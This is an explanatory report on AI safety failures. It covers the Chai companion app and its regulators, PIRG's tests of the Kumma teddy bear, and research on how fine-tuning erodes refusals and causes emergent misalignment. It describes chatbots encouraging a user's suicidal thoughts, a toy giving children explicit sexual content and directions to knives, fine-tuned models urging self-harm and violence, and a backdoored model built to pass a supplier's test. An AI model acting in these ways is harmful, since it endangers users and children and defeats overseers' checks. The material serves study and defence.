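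Chai still moved to larger models, reaching 24 billion weights in October 2024 and adding two models with 235 billion in December 2025. CHAI does not name the maker of those two, but their label, "235B A22B", matches that of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. CHAI says the two models raised screen time and revenue by 25% each.

Chai's user figures are hard to reconcile. The 2023 paper mentions millions of daily users, but the timeline gives 500,000 for that October and a little over a million for January 2025. The revenue figures are more consistent. A company press release, PRUnderground's *CHAI AI, Backed by CoreWeave and AMD, Hits $80M ARR* (2026), put annual revenue at $80 million at the end of March 2026 and estimated the company's value at $2.4 billion. Another release, PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), put revenue above $100 million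 by July. Chai still had only about 15 staff. In 2023 the founders could plausibly have said they lacked the people and money for a safety team. Chai now chooses to stay small, and with more than $6 million of revenue per employee, it can afford such a team.

In its July release, Chai announced a new safety system with more human oversight and better moderation of user-created characters. Staff try to get past the safeguards and then fix the weaknesses they find. Beauchamp called the new version the safest the company had ever made. That may be true, but the release contains no test results. Chai also presents it as a virtue that the team worked from nine to nine on a Saturday to ship the system as fast as possible.

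Outside evidence from before July is unfavorable to Chai. Guido Scorza, then on the board of the Italian privacy regulator, described his own test of a Chai companion in September 2024. When he told it that he was tired of living, it encouraged the thought. In March 2026 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that the app did not direct users to help when Chai's systems detected signs of self-harm, although Chai had promised three years earlier that it would. The regulator also found that the company had not acted against users below the minimum age in its terms.

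### Regulators, courts and app stores

Belgian authorities began investigating Chai in July 2024 after a complaint from Pierre Dewitte, a legal researcher. In August 2025, 44 US state attorneys general sent a letter warning Chai and other companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children (Louisiana Attorney General, *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states*).

A second letter concerned Chai's business model. In December a group of US Attorneys General (2025) told Chai and twelve other companies that manipulating users to increase retention is a "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's autonomy, and that it might break state law. They asked the companies to separate safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue, and to judge staff and executives on safety as well as growth. That month Chai deployed its two largest models and counted the rise in screen time as a success.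 Chai has 15 people, so anyone who decided about safety would probably also have a stake in revenue.

Lawsuits have so far concentrated on bigger companies. In January 2026, Kentucky brought the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, against Chai's rival Character.AI (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Moen reviewed court records from cases against Character.AI and OpenAI and found that by October 25, 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury (*ai chatbot lawsuits*, 2026). California now has a law on companion chatbots, which gives regulators and users more specific duties to cite.

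Chai has no model supplier that can cut it off, but it depends on Apple and Google to distribute its app. PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* reported that the app went missing from both companies' stores in October 2023, so new users could not install it. The disappearance may have had nothing to do with safety, but it shows how a store can stop a company from gaining customers whatever model it uses. In July 2026, Beauchamp praised the safety of Chai's new version while Apple was reviewing it.

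Apple has since tightened its rules. Yildirim (2026), in *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps*, reports that from November 16 developers must declare whether an app offers romantic or sexual content with an AI companion, and that such apps get a minimum rating of 18+. Developers of existing apps have until January 12, 2027. The rating alone does not keep children out, though parents can use it to block an app. The change will make little difference to Chai, whose App Store page, *CHAI*, already showed an 18+ rating in May. The page advertised "endless conversations" and offered subscriptions from $13.99 a month.

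## Kumma: a talking toy on a rented model

FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore, rented a model that had been through safety training, unlike the one Chai used for its characters. Its $99 teddy bear, Kumma, ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nothing suggests that FoloToy had fine-tuned the model or removed any of its refusals. In November 2025 a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund, found that the bear would still say where to find knives and discuss sex in detail.

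### PIRG's tests

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG's annual report on dangerous toys, describes tests of four toys with built-in chatbots. The $97 Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to 5 on two of these toys, but the third, Kumma, had no age setting.

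| Toy | Price and advertised age | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | $99, no age given | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed many explicit sexual topics |
| Grok, a stuffed rocket (Curio) | $99, ages 3 to 12 | Plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot (Miko) | $199, ages 5 to 10 | Plastic bags, matches | Remembered a few prompts at most |

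In short exchanges, all three toys usually avoided adult subjects. When asked what cocaine is, Kumma said that it is a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun, an answer many parents would accept.

The long conversations went much worse. One began with the cartoon character Peppa Pig and ideas for a date. When the researcher mentioned kink, Kumma listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations it explained sexual positions and, unprompted, brought up sexual roleplay between teachers and students and between parents and children. The researcher had kept asking about sex, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. They were surprised that the bear kept adding new explicit ideas.

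Kumma also became known for explaining how to light a match. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) attributes this to GPT-4o, but the instructions that Murray and colleagues quote came from a test with Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Owners could choose that model on FoloToy's website, so the bear had more than one model supplier before OpenAI took any action.

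PIRG presents these answers as samples and does not estimate how often a toy fails. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) reports that 27% of outputs from three toys, including Miko 3 but not Kumma, were not appropriate for children. The test accounts were set to ages 6 to 13.

### How a model with its safety training intact can fail

Much of what Kumma said would have been acceptable from ChatGPT to an adult. An adult who asks where people keep knives probably needs one for an ordinary task, and one who asks about kink may want a frank answer with advice about consent, which is roughly what Kumma gave. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests that are dangerous from anyone. It helps less with requests that are inappropriate only from a five-year-old, particularly if the model receives a transcript instead of audio of the child's voice. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under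 13 may use any of its models, so it did not have young children in mind as users.

The instructions a toy maker sends to the model with each request set the toy's persona and can also describe its audience. But a childlike persona doesn't make the content suitable for children. In the test with Mistral Large, Kumma explained how to light a match while calling the listener "little buddy", warning that matches are for grown-ups, and comparing blowing one out to blowing out a birthday candle. A friendly persona can also make the content less suitable. Kumma asked follow-up questions to keep the conversation going, and in the conversation about kink those questions led to more explicit material.

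Long conversations also weaken the safeguards. In an August 2025 statement quoted by Murray and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in them. A chatbot normally rereads the conversation before each reply. If the toy maker's instructions take up 200 words and the conversation has reached 6,000, the instructions are only about 3% of what the model reads. The rest may include several answers that have already gone too far, which makes another more likely. Miko 3 retained little from one prompt to the next, which made it duller but safer, since nobody could lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject.

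An external filter could have stopped many of the bad answers, but it would have to be designed for children. A general filter for sexual content might have caught the talk of kink. It would probably have passed the answer about knives, which contains no harmful language but is dangerous to give a child.

### Which protections were FoloToy's job

OpenAI made its customer responsible for this work. When PIRG asked about toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies that deploy its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also offered tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its service for violations. Murray and colleagues could not find out whether toy makers had to use the tools.

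FoloToy therefore had to choose a suitable model, tell it that the listener was a child, filter both sides of the conversation for the child's age, and limit how long the bear retained what it heard. It also needed to test the bear in conversations lasting a whole afternoon, with every model it offered. It could do all of this without access to the weights. Curio's rocket shows that a small company could do better. The rocket may also have used an OpenAI model. Curio does not identify the model, but it lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data.

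OpenAI still bears some responsibility. It had not released a chatbot for children under 13, yet it let toy makers build one from the same models and relied on them to make it safe. It also knew more than a toy company could about how its safeguards weaken in long conversations. Its monitoring did not catch Kumma before PIRG did, but there may have been few similar conversations to find, because adults staged the ones in PIRG's tests.

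### Suspension, audit and return

PIRG published its findings on November 13, 2025. By the next day, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling Kumma around the same time, and the OECD's record of the withdrawal is dated November 15. The company's marketing director, Hugo Wu, promised an audit of the model's safety, content filters, data protection and child safeguards, as OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children* reports. FoloToy then told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products.

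After a week-long audit, FoloToy announced on November 24 that it was gradually resuming sales, and three days later its website offered the bear at the old price (Malay Mail, 2025). FoloToy said it had strengthened content moderation and added safety rules through its cloud system. Changes made there could presumably reach bears that families already owned.

The model the bear used after its return is harder to establish. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still advertised GPT-4o. Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, on the menu where owners choose what powers the bear, and inferred that the suspension was over. But MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that the website named Coze, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name does not identify the model.

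In March 2026, it was still unclear which model Kumma used. FoloToy claimed to offer GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore considers whether FoloToy made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. An open-weight model would not be GPT-5.1, because OpenAI has not published GPT-5.1's weights. The default model was most likely Coze, since FoloToy had little reason to name it falsely, but parents had no way to check.

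### What suppliers ask a toy maker

That month PIRG's researchers also signed up with five suppliers to test how easily a developer could get access to a model for a children's product. Landymore reports what each supplier asked them and what age rules it had.

| Supplier | Questions at sign-up | Rules on children |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Basic details, such as an email address and credit card | Its own chatbot is for ages 13 and over; toy makers may use its models if they protect minors |
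| Google | Basic details | Developers may not use its models in products for minors |
| Meta | Basic details | Its own chatbot is for ages 13 and over |
| xAI | Basic details | Its own chatbot is for ages 13 and over |
| Anthropic | Also the intended use, and whether the product was for minors | Its own chatbot is for ages 18 and over |

The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. They also found at least five toys advertised online as running on Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban. Some of those claims may be false, but a supplier that doesn't ask what a customer is building will have trouble enforcing such a ban.

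A developer could lie in answering Anthropic's questions, so they are a weak safeguard by themselves. Asking them would still give a supplier a list of customers who say they are making products for children. R.J. Cross, one of PIRG's researchers, told Landymore that she would want at least that. The supplier could then apply stricter filters to those accounts or test the products itself. It would also have better grounds for closing an account if the developer had lied.

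OpenAI replied that all developers must follow its strict policies on minors, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to children. The reply describes what happens after a product is in use and does not address PIRG's complaint about sign-up. An identity check at sign-up would make it harder for a suspended company to return under a new name, but OpenAI requires one only for certain models and features.

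OpenAI's November 2026 approval rule does not close this gap. It exempts products that only build a model into their own features (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, 2026), so the maker of a talking bear can normally still launch without review.

### What the suspension achieved

Kumma had improved when PIRG retested it in December 2025. The bear no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in a harder test the following year, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. PIRG's repeated tests are better evidence than FoloToy's description of its own audit.

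OpenAI's suspension, the bad publicity and the loss of sales probably all contributed to this, and they came within days of one another. A halt to sales leaves the bears already sold unchanged, whereas the suspension should have cut them off from OpenAI's models. But their owners could select Mistral's model instead, and FoloToy soon had a replacement from ByteDance. Latitude had needed months to leave OpenAI, but a toy maker that already offers a choice of models can switch almost at once.

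Similar toys remained on the market after the Kumma case. In PIRG's December 2025 tests, a plastic bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three also talked about sex. OpenAI looked into Alilo's use of its API, and Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a rigorous review. When PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026, the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and a $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to find knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, the same weakness PIRG had found in Kumma a year earlier.

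Outsiders keep finding these failures after the toys are on sale. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 AI toys on the British market with no evidence of safety testing. The children's advocacy group Fairplay and about 100 experts and organisations had already asked toy makers to disclose how they design and test their products. On November 23, 2026, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe.

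*Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on December 2 Amazon announced that brands would need its approval to sell AI toys and would have to meet additional safety and privacy standards. Walmart and Macy's had reportedly made similar moves about two weeks earlier. A manufacturer cannot avoid a shop's rule by changing suppliers, but it can change the model over the internet after the shop has approved the toy, and a single test before sale would not detect that change. FoloToy also sells Kumma on its own website, where Amazon's rule does not apply.

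## Fine-tuning experiments: how customisation weakens safety training

FoloToy apparently did not modify its rented model. Many startups fine-tune a model to write in the company's style or handle a particular kind of question well. Their training examples are usually harmless, such as old support tickets. Since 2023, researchers have found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, sometimes drastically. A startup that tests the model only on its new task will not notice the change.

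### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning two models that were popular at the time: Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through the API. Both companies had put a great deal of work into safety training.

To measure how much of the safety training survived fine-tuning, the team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the suppliers' usage policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The percentages below are the share of requests whose answers got the worst score, before and after fine-tuning.

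| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples meant to weaken refusals, with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca: harmless instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly: harmless instructions and answers | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
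| LLaVA-Instruct: harmless questions about images | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

For the ten examples without openly harmful content, the table gives the worst of several runs. The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own standing instructions to the model, which stayed the same before and after training.

The small harmful datasets represent a customer who wants an unsafe model. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. An ordinary startup is more like someone using Alpaca or Dolly, datasets that developers had widely used to make models more helpful. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from about 18. Llama's count rose from one to about 53.

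In every run on harmless data, fine-tuning weakened the models' safety training more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on most other prohibited subjects. A startup that tested only a few questions about violence or hate speech could therefore miss most of the change. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students, trusts the supplier's safety training, and discovers that it has weakened only when the tutor gives a pupil something dangerous.

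The Alpaca and Dolly datasets train a model to follow instructions of almost every kind, while many startups use narrower data, such as insurance claims alone. Later experiments suggest that this difference matters.

### Why nothing in the training protects refusals

Each training example consists of standing instructions *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the developer wants. The training program starts from the model's weights θ and searches for a change Δθ that minimises

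−Σ log p(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; θ + Δθ),

where the sum runs over all the examples and p is the probability that the changed model writes exactly the wanted answer. If that probability is 0.5, the example adds 0.69 to the total. If it is 0.9, the example adds only 0.11. Minimising the total therefore maximises the log-probability of the wanted answers.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a thousand cooking questions, and the model's chance of refusing to write ransomware falls from 99% to 20% during training. That drop doesn't affect the training loss, because no example mentions ransomware. Safety training determined the starting weights, but the loss has no term that penalises moving away from the behaviour it produced.

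The formula has no term for grammar or geography either, yet fine-tuned models usually keep most of both. So it explains why refusals can fade, but not why they often fade faster than everything else.

### Safety in the first few words

A year later, some of the same researchers proposed an explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Each token in a reply depends on those before it. Even a model that never had safety training is unlikely to produce a harmful continuation after "I cannot", because refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into help. Safety training can therefore succeed by teaching the model a few opening words.

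Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but this fell to 2.1% when the team made each reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the harmful share from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B.

The researchers also compared the two versions of each model token by token. At each position in a harmful answer, they calculated

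D = Σ p_safe(*v*) log [p_safe(*v*) / p_base(*v*)],

summing over every token *v* that could come next. D is zero when the safety-trained model and the base model assign the same probabilities, and grows as they differ. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a reply was under way, the safety-trained model behaved much like the base model.

If a model's safety depends on the first few words of its response, a little training can replace them. Training Llama on harmful examples changed the probabilities of the opening tokens most, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. Harmless examples could plausibly have the same effect more slowly, since nearly all of them begin by answering rather than refusing.

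Newer work on harmless data supports part of this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful replies to the same 330 requests rose from zero to 59.6%. When they made the fine-tuned model start each reply with an apology, the share dropped to 2.1%, as the explanation predicts. But in a version with less of the extra safety training, the same opening only reduced the share from 85.7% to 34.9%, so fine-tuning had changed more than how the replies began.

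Guo and colleagues locate the change in the model's last layers, just before it picks a word. After fine-tuning, an internal signal towards refusal still grew as the model processed a harmful request, but a signal towards compliance grew sooner and became stronger. The model could apparently still recognise the request as harmful. In another test, they copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model picks its next word directly from that state, so copying it should transfer nearly the whole decision.

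Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found a similar limit to the explanation. They identified 50 tokens, including "cannot", that a safety-trained model is much more likely than its base model to use when answering harmful requests. Making these tokens likelier in the base model cut its harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while forbidding them raised the figure only to 41.5%. A few refusal words are enough to make a model behave safely, but other things also keep it from doing harm.

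The first-words account also gives little idea of when refusals will fail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful data, and took the difference *V* between its weights and the original's as a harmful direction. At each step *t* of a harmless run they then measured how far the weights had moved that way:

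(θ_t − θ_0) · *V* / ‖*V*‖.

When researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, its weights moved steadily further from their original values. They moved quickly at first, while safety fell only from about 5 to 4 on the researchers' scale. The drift then slowed, but safety fell to below 1. A startup whose first small fine-tune passed every test therefore can't assume that a larger one will.

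### What an ordinary fine-tune costs

Some of the most alarming results come from training that would have ruined the product. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

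| Model and method | Harmful answers: before, after 100 examples, after 5,000 | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4%, 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3%, 4.5%, 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

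Changing all of Llama's weights made it unsafe after 100 examples, but its MMLU score also fell by nearly 14 points, and after 5,000 examples it did little better than guessing. A company would probably notice such a large loss of ability. The LoRA result is more worrying because the usual quality checks would have found little wrong. After 5,000 examples, Llama answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but had lost only about three points on MMLU. Qwen hardly changed when fine-tuned with the same method and data.

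How much fine-tuning weakens safety training also depends on the task. Wang, Shi and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 7% to 8%, and on another set it fell slightly. One possible reason is that producing topic labels gives the model no practice in carrying out open-ended instructions.

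Published models also show smaller safety losses. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight Hugging Face models related to Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On a 100-point safety scale, they scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the original. But the eight include the base model, which never had the original's safety training, and leaving it out reduces the average loss to about 3.1 points. Most of that loss comes from a single model, and one of the others scored 6.2 points higher than the original. A group of small Qwen models showed no average loss of safety.

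Fine-tuning on harmless data often does little damage to a model's safety training, but occasionally does a great deal. A startup can't easily predict the outcome, because it depends on the combination of model, data and training method. A company that downloads somebody else's fine-tuned model has the same problem, and often doesn't know how the model was trained.

### Emergent misalignment

Where fine-tuning did damage in these experiments, it made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could also make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated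 eradicating humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. It also mattered that the assistant in the examples was giving people harmful code without telling them.

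The best-known rate for the effect is 20%, but it comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even 6% would be intolerable in a product, since the questions were ordinary and the user had done nothing to provoke the answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect can also come from fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, not only on code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, so it cannot be just a loss of refusals.

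"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the bad characters. The study used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of patterns. One pattern, which responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning rewards a model only for making the training answers more likely. Adopting a malicious character does this, but the model also picks up the character's other habits.

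Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns and found stories about villains and domination. The experiments are good evidence for the explanation because directly strengthening the patterns increased misalignment and weakening them reduced it.

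How often the effect occurs is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect from the ordinary damage of fine-tuning. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest models, became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once.

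Domingues and colleagues tried 13 data sets on eight open-weight models and found no clear relation to size. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they measured the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, half of the worst possible increase. The average over all behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, a Mistral model, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, and the training method may have reached too little of the newer Qwen model to affect it.

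These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the other study has 70 billion. Insecure code also scored 0.00 on Betley's original eight questions in that study, where the smaller models became misaligned mostly from other data. But the insecure code did increase discrimination, which the eight questions did not detect, so a startup that used only those questions could miss the change.

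*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment in its experiments, but found that small properties of the training data strongly affected the result. Models also seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, though differences in answer length explained most of the recovery.

Few startups would knowingly train a model on harmful advice, but some might do it by accident, for example by using unchecked answers from an old health forum. In OpenAI's experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only when that code made up 75% of the data. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on good answers to the same questions showed almost no misalignment. A startup with mostly correct data is probably at greater risk from the ordinary loss of refusals than from misalignment.

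### Is a closed model with fine-tuning as risky as an open one?

Stanford HAI's January 2024 brief used the 2023 experiments to argue that lawmakers were paying too much attention to the difference between open and closed models. If a customer could spend 20 cents through an API to remove the safeguards that companies said made closed models safe, the brief argued, then publishing a model's weights would add less risk than people supposed. It advised governments to focus on how companies use models. The brief has the same seven authors as the 2023 study, so it is their interpretation of their own results, not independent support.

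The results support the argument as it applies to refusals. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened refusals more in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, than in Llama, an open one. Researchers have also bypassed the screening of training data on commercial APIs.

Emergent misalignment suggests that fine-tuning can add bad behaviour to a model, contrary to the claim in the brief that it only removes safeguards and reveals bad behaviour underneath. A fine-tuned model can start giving harmful advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. This makes fine-tuning through an API look riskier than it did in the brief, though the same thing can happen to an open model.

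A supplier that runs the training can take precautions that a publisher of weights cannot, such as adding its own safety examples to every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. The supplier can also test the finished model before the customer may use it, but a dishonest customer could get past this test with a hidden trigger. The same team built a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in an ordinary test and to 63.3% when the trigger was present.

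The supplier also keeps its filters and logs. The brief acknowledged that closed models might be better suited to new protections, with some loss of privacy for customers. Its comparison is therefore fair for a supplier that offers fine-tuning without further safeguards, but one that tests, filters and monitors keeps a real advantage and can withdraw the service if these measures fail.

### What a careful startup can do

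The cheapest precaution is to run the same harmful requests through the model before and after fine-tuning, with the instructions the product will use. Qi and colleagues' 330 requests are few enough for any startup to run, and a second model can score the answers. The test should cover many subjects, since the damage varies by subject, and include ordinary questions, since a misaligned model may cause harm without being asked to. The startup also needs to repeat the test after every new round of training. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that seemingly minor changes to the set-up can alter the results substantially.

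Retesting a model after an attempted fix can miss misalignment that remains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes three fixes that reduced emergent misalignment, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including in response to harmless prompts. A startup would have a better chance of finding these cases if it tested with typical messages from its own users as well as standard questions.

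A startup can also mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, into its training data. Early results showed a modest benefit. In the 2023 study, adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, no better than with 250. Stanford HAI wanted customers to have tools for restoring safety measures after fine-tuning, and observed that most companies kept their safeguards private even when they released their models.

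Limiting how far the weights can move is another option. With LoRA, the new weights are

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where W is a frozen table of the model's weights, A and B are two much smaller tables, r is their narrow dimension and α is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. With r equal to 8, A and B together hold about 65,000. This saves money as well as limiting the change, so many startups already use it. Guo and colleagues' results show that it protects well in short runs but less reliably in long ones.

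More precise limits exist. Wang, Shi and colleagues add a penalty to the training formula whenever the model's probabilities for their 50 refusal-related tokens depart from those of the original:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The tests mainly used data that was one-tenth harmful, as might happen if a company failed to clean its records. After training on news articles mixed with harmful examples, ordinary LoRA produced a model that answered 95% of HarmBench's requests. The penalty reduced this to 13.5% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. When mathematics problems replaced the news articles, the model trained with the penalty still answered 29.5% of the requests. When the news data was entirely harmless, there was almost no safety problem to fix, and the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

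These methods are of little use to a company that fine-tunes through an API, because it cannot change the formula or see the weights. SafeLoRA, another such method, needs the weights of both the base model and the safety-trained one, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains. SafeLoRA also failed in several of Wang, Shi and colleagues' tests, including the one on news articles with harmful examples.

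Stopping training earlier is simpler. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not measurably more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task. They could not get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but gentler training removed about three quarters of its misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance. They chose each stopping point from the test results, so a startup can expect somewhat less success on new questions. It would also need to test every saved copy, which takes more work than testing only the finished model.

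If a fine-tuned model fails its test, the startup may be able to repair it. OpenAI's researchers trained their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though the model remained more likely to write insecure code. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to zero with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Most of the repaired models kept their other abilities, but one lost more than ten points on a reading comprehension test. The ability tests would not show whether a repaired model had also begun to refuse harmless requests, which could matter more to customers.

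Han and Takahashi's repair needs no training. They find a direction in the original model's internal activity that separates safe from unsafe behaviour, and use it to make a small addition to the weights of any model fine-tuned from that original. The method reverses the idea behind abliteration, which suppresses refusals. On the small Llama models, it raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss from fine-tuning, and hardly affected general ability or needless refusals. On the Qwen models, safety improvements more often came with lower ability or more refusals of harmless questions.

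An honest startup can therefore take several workable precautions, most of them inexpensive, but a person who holds the weights and wants to remove the model's refusals can skip all of them.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in three stages. The service closed to newcomers on May 7, 2026. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, on July 2 it also closed to customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. For the remaining customers, new training ends on January 6, 2027.

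Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the closed model in the 2023 experiments, to shut down on October 23, 2026.

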